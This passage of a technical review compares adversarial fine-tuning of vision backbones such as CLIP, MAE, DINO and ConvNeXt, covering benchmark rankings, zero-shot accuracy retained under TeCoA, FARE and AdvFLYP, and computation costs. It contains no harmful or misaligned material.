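The agreement is weaker for classification alone, which is the fairer comparison. *Battle of the Backbones* ranks SwinV2-B (a newer version of Swin-B) first for classification, a CLIP ViT-B second and the ConvNeXt-B third. But after adversarial fine-tuning with TRADES, the same kind of ConvNeXt-B is 23 points ahead of the CLIP ViT-B in mean accuracy.

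Rankings within one architecture change even more. The table compares five ViT-B checkpoints, and its adversarial columns show each checkpoint's rank among the five and its mean accuracy over clean, corrupted and attacked images.

| ViT-B pretraining | Ordinary training, all tasks | Adversarial, TRADES | Adversarial, classic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on LAION-2B | first | 1st (42.8%) | 3rd (28.5%) |
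| ImageNet-21k labels, then ImageNet-1k labels | close second | 4th (25.9%) | 4th (25.0%) |
| MAE | behind ImageNet-21k labels | 3rd (36.4%) | 2nd (35.5%) |
| DINO | behind ImageNet-21k labels | 5th (17.8%) | 5th (22.1%) |
| ImageNet-1k labels | behind the self-supervised methods as a group | 2nd (41.7%) | 1st (37.7%) |

Only CLIP keeps its rank after adversarial fine-tuning, and only with TRADES. The checkpoint trained on two rounds of labels falls 13 to 16 points behind the one trained on ImageNet-1k labels alone, although *Battle of the Backbones* reported it 5 points ahead on ImageNet after ordinary training. Singh and colleagues had found only that ImageNet-21k pretraining did not help on ImageNet itself.

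Adversarial training can also create a gap between checkpoints. DINO and MAE performed equally well on ImageNet after standard fine-tuning, but MAE did much better than DINO with both adversarial losses.

However, the two benchmarks differ in much more than the attack:

- **Tasks.** Only Aircraft and Flowers appear among the classification datasets of both. The ordinary ranking also counts ImageNet, CIFAR-100, satellite images and chest X-rays, and its overall version adds object detection, segmentation and image retrieval.
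- **Training.** The ordinary runs lasted 100 epochs, with heavy augmentation and lower learning rates for earlier layers, as in the MAE recipe. The adversarial runs lasted 50 epochs. The ordinary classification ranking also mixes in linear probing and runs on 1% or 10% of the ImageNet training images.
- **Scores.** *Battle of the Backbones* averages how many standard deviations a checkpoint lies above or below the mean in each test. The adversarial scores add up accuracies, three fifths of them under attack.
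- **Candidates.** The adversarial benchmark includes a CLIP ConvNeXt-B and CoAtNet-2, a mix of convolution and attention that took second and third place by Borda score. The ordinary one has neither.

A change of task alone would not normally reorder the checkpoints this much. *Battle of the Backbones* found that rankings on different tasks agree closely, with Spearman correlations typically above 0.8. But those correlations cover many architectures, so five versions of one network could change order without lowering them much. CLIP's rank also depends on how the attack strength changes during training.

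Finding out how much the mismatch matters would take little work. The best settings for every checkpoint in the adversarial benchmark are public, and repeating those runs without attacks would supply the missing standard accuracies. The extra runs would need about a tenth of the original computation, because the ten attack steps account for most of it.

### Abilities outside the target task

CLIP can classify images from a dataset it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Its text encoder turns a phrase for each class, such as "This is a photo of a goldfinch", into a vector, and CLIP picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. To measure how much of this ability survives adversarial fine-tuning, researchers can fine-tune the image encoder against attacks on one dataset, leave the text encoder unchanged, and test the model on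 other datasets.

TeCoA, the standard method for this, trains the image encoder on labelled images. With c_k for the cosine similarity between the attacked image and the text for class k, and y for the correct class, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp(c_y)}{\sum_k\exp(c_k)}$$

This is classic adversarial training with class names in place of a new final layer. FARE, the label-free method in *Robust CLIP*, instead keeps the features f of the attacked image close to the original CLIP's features f₀ of the unaltered one:

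$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

In both methods, the attack searches for the change δ that maximizes the loss. TeCoA trains the network only to separate the classes in its training set, while FARE trains it to keep all the original features, including features that aren't needed to separate the classes.

*Diversifying Counterattacks*, from November 2025, gives the results by dataset. It mainly studies a defence that does not change CLIP's weights, but its largest table has separate columns for networks adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, which contains small images from 200 ImageNet classes. A superscript 1 or 4 after a method's name marks a training budget of 1/255 or 4/255. The table below gives clean accuracy for TeCoA and FARE on nine of the 16 test datasets. Its last row gives average accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, regardless of the training budget.

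| Test dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 1/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 1/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 96.4% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 91.8% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.7% | 71.6% | 64.4% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| Pets | 87.4% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| Flowers | 65.4% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
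| Food101 (dishes) | 83.9% | 30.0% | 21.9% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 20.9% | 15.2% | 38.7% | 32.1% |
| Aircraft | 20.1% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 16.4% | 17.5% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Average clean accuracy, 16 datasets | 61.5% | 40.2% | 35.6% | 51.0% | 46.2% |
| Average robust accuracy, 16 datasets | 0.1% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

CLIP loses the largest share of its accuracy on datasets whose classes differ in small details. TeCoA at 4/255 retains 85% of CLIP's accuracy on STL10, but only 29% on Cars, 26% on Food101 and 17% on Aircraft. FARE at the same budget retains 92%, 62%, 50% and 39% on the same datasets. This fits the difference between their training objectives, since TeCoA's requires separating only 200 broad classes, which doesn't depend on the details that distinguish two car models. The averages slightly understate the damage,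 because they include a two-class set of tissue scans on which the original CLIP scores 53%, barely above guessing.

A larger training set reduces the forgetting. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, trained TeCoA and FARE at 1/255 on the full ImageNet. Over the 14 test datasets that the two papers share, TeCoA averaged 51.4% clean accuracy, compared with 39.9% after training on Tiny ImageNet. FARE averaged 59.5%, compared with 51.0%. On Food101, TeCoA reached 55.8% instead of 30.0%. The two papers' scores for the original CLIP are within half a point of each other on every shared dataset except EuroSAT, so both probably started from the same network. Other differences between their recipes may contribute, but much of the loss in the table seems to come from the narrow training set.

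### Does keeping CLIP's own objective preserve more?

Xing and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's pretraining. Their method, AdvFLYP, keeps CLIP's loss for matching images with captions but applies it to attacked images. They sampled one million image-text pairs from the web, slightly fewer than the number of images in ImageNet. In each batch of 256 pairs, the attack alters all the images together to make them as hard as possible to match with their captions, and the image encoder then learns to match them correctly.

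The full version adds two penalties. Write f for the network in training, f₀ for the original CLIP, and N for the number of images in the batch. With all feature vectors scaled to length one and collected in a matrix for the whole batch, the feature penalty is

$$L_{\text{feat}}=\frac1N\Big(\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x+\delta)\|+\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\Big)$$

The feature penalty keeps the current network's features for an attacked image close to both the original CLIP's features for that attacked image and the current network's features for the unaltered image. The output penalty makes the same two comparisons between probabilities over the captions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

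The full version averages 38.39% robust accuracy over 14 datasets and three attacks at 1/255, compared with 33.00% for TeCoA and 22.08% for FARE. Its clean accuracy is 55.84%, or 90% of the original CLIP's. FARE keeps the most clean accuracy, at 59.45%, or 96% of the original's.

These averages can depend heavily on the attack used. TGA-ZSR, a rival method that adds a term to TeCoA to guide the network's attention, scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. The next table therefore uses only AutoAttack. It separates the effects of data, loss and penalties for models trained at 1/255.

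| Training images and text | Loss | Penalties | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | – | – | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet, no text | FARE | – | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| ImageNet, class names | cross-entropy (TeCoA) | none | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| ImageNet, class names | contrastive | none | 51.66% | 31.23% |
| ImageNet, class names | cross-entropy | both | 54.22% | 33.88% |
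| ImageNet, generated captions | contrastive | both | not given | 36.93% |
| Web images and captions | contrastive (AdvFLYP) | none | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| Web images and captions | contrastive | output only | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| Web images and captions | contrastive | features only | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| Web images and captions | contrastive | both | 55.84% | 37.74% |

With ImageNet images and class names, changing only the loss from cross-entropy to contrastive lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points. This test puts the contrastive loss at a disadvantage, though. A random batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes contains about 33 pairs with the same class name, and the loss treats matching one image in a pair to the other's identical text as an error.

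Xing and colleagues had a generative model describe every ImageNet image in up to 50 words. With the same images and both penalties, replacing class names and cross-entropy with these captions and the contrastive loss raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points. Replacing the captioned ImageNet with web image-text pairs added only another 0.8 points. The gain in robustness therefore seems to come mostly from varied text used with a loss that can exploit it, and much less from web images. Whether the same is true of clean accuracy is unknown, because the captioned run has no published clean result.

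Pretraining on web images gave higher robust accuracy than pretraining on captioned ImageNet on Cars (24.6% vs. 19.3%) and on the scene dataset SUN397 (34.4% vs. 29.0%). Captioned ImageNet did better on Pets (65.0% vs. 59.9%), perhaps because ImageNet includes many dog breeds.

The penalties matter about as much as the captions. On web pairs, the two penalties together added 2.8 points of robust accuracy and 1.6 points of clean accuracy. The output penalty accounted for nearly all the robust gain, while the feature penalty alone raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points. On ImageNet with class names, the penalties together added 1.7 points of robust accuracy and 2.9 points of clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

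Making fine-tuning more like CLIP's pretraining did not consistently preserve more of CLIP's abilities, although it should have if the resemblance were what preserved them. CLIP's pretraining updated both encoders, but updating the text encoder along with the image encoder during fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%. Pretraining also used batches of about 32,000 pairs, but increasing the fine-tuning batch from 256 to 512 or 1,024 raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

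FARE also complicates the argument, because it uses neither captions nor CLIP's loss, yet retains more clean accuracy than any version of AdvFLYP. Part of the reason may be that FARE changes the network less, since its robust accuracy is 17 points lower than the full AdvFLYP's. A fair test would tune the methods to equal robust accuracy and then compare what each model has lost from pretraining. The Tiny ImageNet results do not settle this either, because FARE at 4/255 still has higher clean and lower robust accuracy than TeCoA at 1/255.

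Most of the forgetting comes from the attacks, even when the fine-tuning data resemble CLIP's pretraining data. Fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs without attacks left average clean accuracy essentially unchanged at 62.1%, and fine-tuning on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images lowered it to 60.5%. With the full AdvFLYP on 100,000 web pairs, accuracy was 53.7%. The recipes differ, so the drop of 8.5 points only roughly estimates the attacks' effect. With a million pairs, AdvFLYP recovered about two of those points.

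Some abilities weaken whichever method is used. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, the original CLIP scored 29.7%, TeCoA with the output penalty 12.3%, and the full AdvFLYP 13.3%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and places, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 21.5% for TeCoA with the penalty and 22.4% for AdvFLYP. On ImageNet, TeCoA with the penalty improved on the original CLIP, from 59.8% to 61.7%, but AdvFLYP fell to 52.4%. Training on labels evidently raises accuracy on the classes it covers and lowers it on others.

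All of these AdvFLYP networks were trained at 1/255, a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the full version of AdvFLYP keeps only 4.0% robust accuracy and TeCoA 2.5%. When TeCoA was trained on Tiny ImageNet, it lost more zero-shot ability on most datasets as the budget grew. AdvFLYP would probably also lose more if trained at 4/255, but how much more is unknown.

### What nobody has measured for MAE and contrastive checkpoints

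MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO have no text encoder, so zero-shot classification cannot measure what they lose in adversarial fine-tuning. Final accuracy on the target task cannot measure it either, because a network can learn to recognise cars in adversarial images while losing everything it learned about birds in pretraining. A limited search found no published measurements of this loss for these checkpoints.

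Two other tests could fill the gap. The first would be to adversarially fine-tune an MAE or MoCo v3 checkpoint on one dataset, freeze it, train linear classifiers on several other datasets, and compare the results with those from the original checkpoint. The second, image retrieval, would be closer to the CLIP test because it compares features directly and needs no new layer. *Battle of the Backbones* already ranks ordinary checkpoints by how well they retrieve pictures of the same bird species or landmark, which would supply the retrieval scores before adversarial training.

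Linear probing and retrieval would not suit every checkpoint equally well. MAE does poorly on both before any fine-tuning, so its scores have little room to fall and might even rise as the network learns to separate classes. A fairer test for MAE would fully fine-tune the adversarially trained network on a second task and compare the result with that of the original checkpoint fine-tuned on the same task. This would show whether the network still holds the pretrained information that MAE needs full fine-tuning to use.

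## How much computation does each starting point need, and when is a robust checkpoint better?

The computation needed to produce an adversarially trained network depends on the attack, the number of training images and, if you count it, the pretraining. A robust checkpoint moves some of this computation from fine-tuning to pretraining, so it should help most when little computation is available for fine-tuning.

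### The cost of one update

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass through the network, which gives the loss, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient. Every attack step takes another such pair. With K attack steps, an adversarial update costs about K + 1 pairs, and a run of E epochs on N images costs

$$C \approx N\,E\,(K+1)$$

image passes, where an image pass is one forward and one backward pass for one image. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, put the relative costs of one, two and three attack steps at 1, 1.5 and 2, which matches the rule's 2, 3 and 4 passes.

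TRADES takes about K + 2 passes per image instead of K + 1 because it also needs the network's output for the unaltered image. The extra pass adds 9% to the computation with ten attack steps and 33% with two. The gradual schedule of Ngnawé and colleagues needs less computation than training at a fixed strength if the software skips the attack while the perturbation budget is zero. With seven attack steps and 12 attack-free epochs out of 50, the run takes 12 + 38 × 8 = 316 passes per image instead of 400.

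The table shows the rule applied to the two most common settings: ImageNet-1k with two attack steps, and a small dataset (Stanford Cars) with ten attack steps. The last column adds an ordinary checkpoint pretrained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k. The 300 epochs are an assumption because the length of pretraining varies.

| Adversarial training | Passes per training image | Total image passes | Total with pretraining |
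|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, 50 epochs, K = 2 | 150 | 192 million | 576 million |
| ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs, K = 2 | 900 | 1,152 million | 1,536 million |
| Cars, 5 epochs, K = 10 | 55 | 0.4 million | 384 million |
| Cars, 50 epochs, K = 10 | 550 | 3.8 million | 388 million |

Pretraining triples the total computation for the short ImageNet run and adds a third to the total for the long one. On Cars, pretraining takes about a hundred times as much computation as even the longer fine-tuning run.

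The pretraining objectives also need different amounts of computation. An MAE encoder processes only a quarter of each image, so 800 epochs take it about as much computation as 200 ordinary epochs, or 256 million image passes. The small decoder adds some more. Contrastive methods process at least two views of each image, which at least doubles the computation per epoch. Pretraining the CLIP ConvNeXt-B used in the fine-tuning studies took 13 billion image passes, 34 times as many as the assumed label run, and also required processing the captions.

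Robust pretraining takes less computation than CLIP pretraining. Wang and colleagues list a robust ConvNeXt-B that was trained on 384 million images with three attack steps each. It is apparently the checkpoint that Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned. Counting the training pass on each image, its pretraining took 1.5 billion image passes, which is four times the total assumed for supervised pretraining and about an eighth of CLIP's.

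Training a robust checkpoint instead of downloading one takes as much computation as 400 of the 50-epoch runs on Cars, so it only makes sense for a network that will be used for many tasks.

### What can five epochs achieve?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* repeated its whole benchmark with 5 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 50, which gives about 5 weight updates on the flower dataset and 35 on Cars. The four highest Borda scores went to two robust checkpoints, a ConvNeXt-T and a ResNet-50, each fine-tuned separately with the two losses. But the highest sum score was 7.73 out of 30, a mean accuracy of 25.8%, compared with 66.0% for the best network after 50 epochs.

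The table gives the place by Borda score among the 80 combinations of checkpoint and loss, with mean accuracy in brackets.

| Checkpoint, after 5 epochs | TRADES | Classic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, robust | 1st (20.2%) | 3rd (25.8%) |
| ResNet-50, robust | 4th (14.4%) | 2nd (22.0%) |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | 8th (11.2%) | 24th (3.2%) |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP on LAION-2B | 7th (15.4%) | 29th (3.2%) |
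| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1k labels | 28th (21.4%) | 36th (10.7%) |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k labels | 57th (19.3%) | 50th (7.8%) |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k labels | 27th (13.9%) | 6th (9.1%) |
| ViT-B, CLIP on LAION-2B | 15th (16.3%) | 14th (2.5%) |
| ViT-B, MAE | 72nd (2.2%) | 55th (5.1%) |
| ViT-B, DINO | 80th (1.2%) | 41st (3.6%) |

A DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k labels, ranked fifth. MAE and DINO did worst among the pretraining objectives. MAE's poor result fits the idea that its features need long training.

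Ranks below the first few mean little, however. Of the 80 combinations, 34 average less than 5% accuracy, and a network that gave every image the same answer would average about 1.8% on these six datasets. That network would keep its 1.8% under attack, while one that has learned to classify unaltered images but not to resist attacks can drop to zero. Since three of the five test conditions are attacks, the network that always gives the same answer can get the higher Borda score. This is probably why the CLIP ViT-B ranks 14th with a mean accuracy of 2.5%, while the ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-22k labels ranks 57th with 19.3%.

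The next table compares each robust checkpoint with an ordinary one of the same architecture, trained on ImageNet-1k labels, so the two don't differ in architecture or data. A positive number means the robust checkpoint had the higher mean accuracy.

| Robust minus ordinary, in points | 5 epochs, TRADES | 5 epochs, classic | 50 epochs, TRADES | 50 epochs, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | −10.2 | −7.5 | +0.7 | −2.1 |
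| ViT-B | −4.4 | −4.3 | −10.7 | −11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | +1.8 | +22.5 | −3.0 | −11.9 |
| DeiT-S | −13.8 | −0.4 | +21.2 | +9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | +3.6 | +16.8 | +3.2 | +13.0 |

The average difference is under a point for both training lengths, and after 5 epochs the robust checkpoint is ahead in only four of the ten comparisons. This is much weaker support for robust pretraining than the paper suggests by calling it the "clear winner" when resources are limited. However, mean accuracy also includes unaltered and corrupted images, and the high Borda rankings of the robust ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 suggest that they do better under attack. For those two architectures, a robust checkpoint is a sensible choice when there is time for only a few epochs.

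After 50 epochs, the best robust checkpoint, a ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, ranks ninth with a mean accuracy of 55.4%. That is 10.5 points below the best ordinary ConvNeXt-B, but the ordinary one was trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k. The robust checkpoint matches the ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1k labels.

Heuillet and colleagues also advise fine-tuning a robust checkpoint with a different loss from the one used in its pretraining. Changing the loss gave the best robust-checkpoint result on five of the six datasets. But all five of their robust checkpoints came from classic adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant using TRADES. Because TRADES did better overall, the benchmark can't show that the change itself helps.

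### Can a cheap run predict an expensive one?

Heuillet and colleagues recommend linear probing as a low-cost way to find checkpoints that will do well after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Their published sum scores give the following Spearman correlations with the 50-epoch results, over all 40 checkpoints:

| Cheaper test | TRADES | Classic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 0.77 | 0.45 |
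| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 0.52 | 0.10 |

With TRADES, linear probing is useful for ruling out weak checkpoints but less useful for choosing among the strongest. The ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-22k labels came first after 50 epochs, but it ranked fourth of the six ordinary ConvNeXt-B checkpoints in linear probing. Linear probing also underrates MAE, as it does in ordinary training. MAE came sixth of the seven ViT-B checkpoints in linear probing but fourth after full fine-tuning.

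With ten attack steps, adversarial linear probing saves at most about a tenth of the computation of full fine-tuning for the same number of epochs. The attack still has to pass gradients back through the frozen backbone at every step, so only the final weight update takes less computation. Fifty epochs of linear probing predict the final order of the checkpoints better than 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, but they take about nine times as much computation. Linear probing needs less memory and has fewer settings to tune, but testing 40 checkpoints this way would still take a lot of computation. Nobody has reported whether ten epochs of linear probing would predict the final order just as well.

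In linear probing, the eight checkpoints with the highest Borda scores were all robust. The best, a DeiT-S, had a mean accuracy of 30.4%. The best ordinary checkpoint, EVA-02, had a mean accuracy of 27.0% but ranked only 14th by Borda score. EVA-02's accuracy probably came almost entirely from unaltered and corrupted images, because a new final layer can do little to compensate for features that an attack can change freely.

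### When only a few weights may change

Linear probing is the extreme case of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves most of the pretrained weights unchanged. Other methods train small extra layers (adapters), small corrections to the attention weights (LoRA), only the bias terms, or a few extra input tokens (visual prompt tuning). These methods save storage when one backbone is used for many tasks.

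*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested these five methods and full fine-tuning on a ViT-B and a Swin-B, and compared ordinary ImageNet-1k, CLIP and robust ImageNet-1k checkpoints. Training used seven-step PGD at a fixed 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. The robust checkpoint gave higher robust accuracy than the ordinary ImageNet one for every method, architecture and dataset. From an ordinary checkpoint, no parameter-efficient method reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. CLIP did no better than the ordinary ImageNet checkpoint, despite its far larger pretraining set.

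Full fine-tuning was the best method from an ordinary checkpoint, but not from a robust one. Averaged over both datasets, LoRA from a robust checkpoint reached 50.7% robust accuracy on the ViT-B, compared with 44.2% for full fine-tuning, and visual prompt tuning led on the Swin-B with 55.2%, compared with 54.1%.

To explain this, Hua and colleagues measured how much of a network's robustness came from its checkpoint and how much from adversarial fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the robust checkpoints on unaltered images only and counted the remaining robustness as inherited. On Caltech256, linear probing kept at least 20 percentage points more robust accuracy than any other method. For the Swin-B, adversarial fine-tuning supplied 13% of the final robust accuracy in linear probing, 78% in visual prompt tuning and 99% in full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore depends least on inherited robustness,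 which is why it can also succeed from an ordinary checkpoint.

Their own method aims to preserve more of the checkpoint's robustness by first training the final layer against attacks with the backbone frozen, then fine-tuning the rest. For full fine-tuning of a robust Swin-B, this raised average robust accuracy over five datasets from 40.0% to 46.3% and clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.0%. Two thirds of the gain in robust accuracy came from Stanford Dogs, whose images come from ImageNet. Robust accuracy on the other four datasets rose by an average of 2.6 points.

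A mostly frozen robust checkpoint is a good choice only up to about the perturbation budget used in its pretraining. The robust Swin-B was pretrained against attacks at 4/255. On Dogs, linear probing scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at that budget, 31 points more than full fine-tuning with a randomly initialized final layer. At 8/255, linear probing scored 30.9%, below adapters, LoRA, bias tuning and prompt tuning.

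Hua and colleagues also found a way to predict, with little computation, whether linear probing will work for a robust checkpoint. Across 51 trained models, the difference in robust accuracy between linear probing and full fine-tuning had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the same difference in clean accuracy, which is measured without attacks. One ordinary run of each method can therefore show whether adversarial linear probing is worth trying.

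### Does a gradual schedule make CLIP a substitute?

Hua and colleagues trained CLIP at a fixed perturbation strength of 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues found that CLIP performed poorly in this setting. On Caltech256, their CLIP ViT-B reached 23.0% clean and 7.3% robust accuracy at a fixed 8/255, but 70.7% and 33.7% when the strength rose gradually. Much of CLIP's poor results in Hua and colleagues' study may therefore come from the fixed strength, at least for full fine-tuning. Neither study combined a gradual increase with LoRA or another parameter-efficient method.

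Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust checkpoints on three of their tasks. The table compares the robust ConvNeXt-B with the ordinary ones on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Clean / robust accuracy | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, fixed budget | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |
| Robust, schedule | 80.2 / 49.7 | 87.9 / 66.9 | 88.4 / 63.9 |
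| CLIP, schedule | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Labels, schedule | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |

On Cars, scheduled CLIP has 4.8 points more clean accuracy and 5.7 points more robust accuracy than the robust checkpoint. On Caltech256, the robust checkpoint is better on both measures. On Aircraft, CLIP has 3.4 points more clean accuracy but 11.3 points less robust accuracy. With ViT-B networks, CLIP again has higher robust accuracy on Cars, by 9.3 points, and lower robust accuracy on Aircraft, by 9.4 points, and Caltech256, by 11.1 points.

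When the perturbation budget doubles to 8/255, the robust ConvNeXt-B still leads in robust accuracy on Aircraft (48.0% against 34.5%) and Caltech256 (49.9% against 37.2%). On Cars, CLIP leads in expected robustness, with 77.1% against 67.5% for the robust checkpoint at a fixed budget.

So full fine-tuning can work without robust pretraining, and on Cars it does better without it. But a robust checkpoint gave higher robust accuracy on the other two tasks, and it needed no schedule. Using the schedule with the robust checkpoint lowered robust accuracy on Aircraft by 12.3 points, presumably because the attack-free epochs reduced the robustness it already had.

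These pairs don't isolate the effect of robust pretraining, because CLIP was trained on far more images than the robust ConvNeXt-B, which was trained only on ImageNet-1k. The comparison with the label-trained ConvNeXt-B is more informative, because ImageNet-22k and the schedule favored that checkpoint, yet the robust one had higher robust accuracy by 24.0 points on Aircraft, 5.7 on Caltech256 and 10.7 on Cars.

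That result is hard to reconcile with *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, where robust and ordinary ConvNeXt-B checkpoints nearly tied. The difference may come partly from that benchmark's score, since two fifths of its tests involve no attack. The two studies also took their robust checkpoints from different laboratories. The benchmark's longer search for good settings probably helped the ordinary checkpoints more, because those are the ones that fail with poor settings.

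### Adversarial pretraining on web images

All these robust checkpoints were trained on ImageNet. Heuillet and colleagues suspect that robust pretraining gains little from larger networks. In their 50-epoch runs, the average score rose by 12% from medium to large networks for robust checkpoints, compared with 43% for checkpoints with one round of supervised training. But the 12% figure is based on only three medium and two large checkpoints, one of which is the weak robust ViT-B.

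Wang and colleagues found steady gains from scale. Their method, AdvXL, applies CLIP's contrastive loss to attacked web images, using a frozen, pretrained text encoder. Most of the training uses small images and one or two attack steps. A short final stage uses full-size images and three steps.

Wang and colleagues' ablations with a ViT-B on ImageNet-1k show why the computation is manageable. Halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.0 points. Robust accuracy was between 52.5% and 52.6% whether the first stage used one, two or three attack steps. The final stage, by contrast, raised it from 39.3% to 52.5%. Wang and colleagues did not try a first stage without an attack, which would have shown whether an ordinary checkpoint works just as well.

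The largest network in "Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale", a ViT-g with a billion weights, was trained on 5.12 billion image samples from the web collection DataComp-1B. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The robust accuracy was a record in 2024, 11.4 points above the previous best, but training took about 12 times as much computation as for the previous record holder.

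Adding ImageNet-21k to make a ViT-L's training data more varied raised its robust accuracy under PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%, with the total number of images seen held constant. Singh and colleagues had found no benefit from ImageNet-21k for ordinary checkpoints. The extra images may be more useful during adversarial training, though a gain of 1.4 points from one pair of runs is modest evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested AdvXL only on ImageNet, and the ViT-g is more than ten times the size of the networks in the fine-tuning studies. The 71.0% therefore doesn't show that AdvXL is the best starting point for a small dataset.

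### What would an equal budget buy?

The two fine-tuning studies don't match total computation across label prediction, masked autoencoding, contrastive learning and CLIP, and neither do Hua and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. Their rankings compare the checkpoints as downloaded, without accounting for the far greater computation used to pretrain CLIP.

For models trained with labels alone, starting from an ordinary checkpoint seems to have brought little or no gain in final robust accuracy on ImageNet when total computation was about equal. This is based on a rough comparison of two models in Wang and colleagues' list of robust ImageNet models. A ConvNeXt-B trained from random weights reached 55.8% robust accuracy after 1.5 billion image passes. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem started from an ordinary checkpoint, was trained on 320 million attacked images, and reached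 56.3%. Including 300 epochs of ordinary pretraining, it took about 1.3 billion passes with the two attack steps used in Singh and colleagues' main experiments, or 1.7 billion with the three that Wang and colleagues list. The half-point gap is smaller than the standard error of a test on 5,000 images, and the ConvStem may account for it.

The same question is open for CLIP. The first stage of training AdvXL's largest networks took three passes per web image, two for the attack and one for the update. The same computation could train an ordinary CLIP network on about 15 billion unaltered images instead of 5 billion attacked ones. To test which is the better use of computation, researchers could give both networks the same final stage of adversarial training and then fine-tune both on tasks such as Cars and Aircraft.
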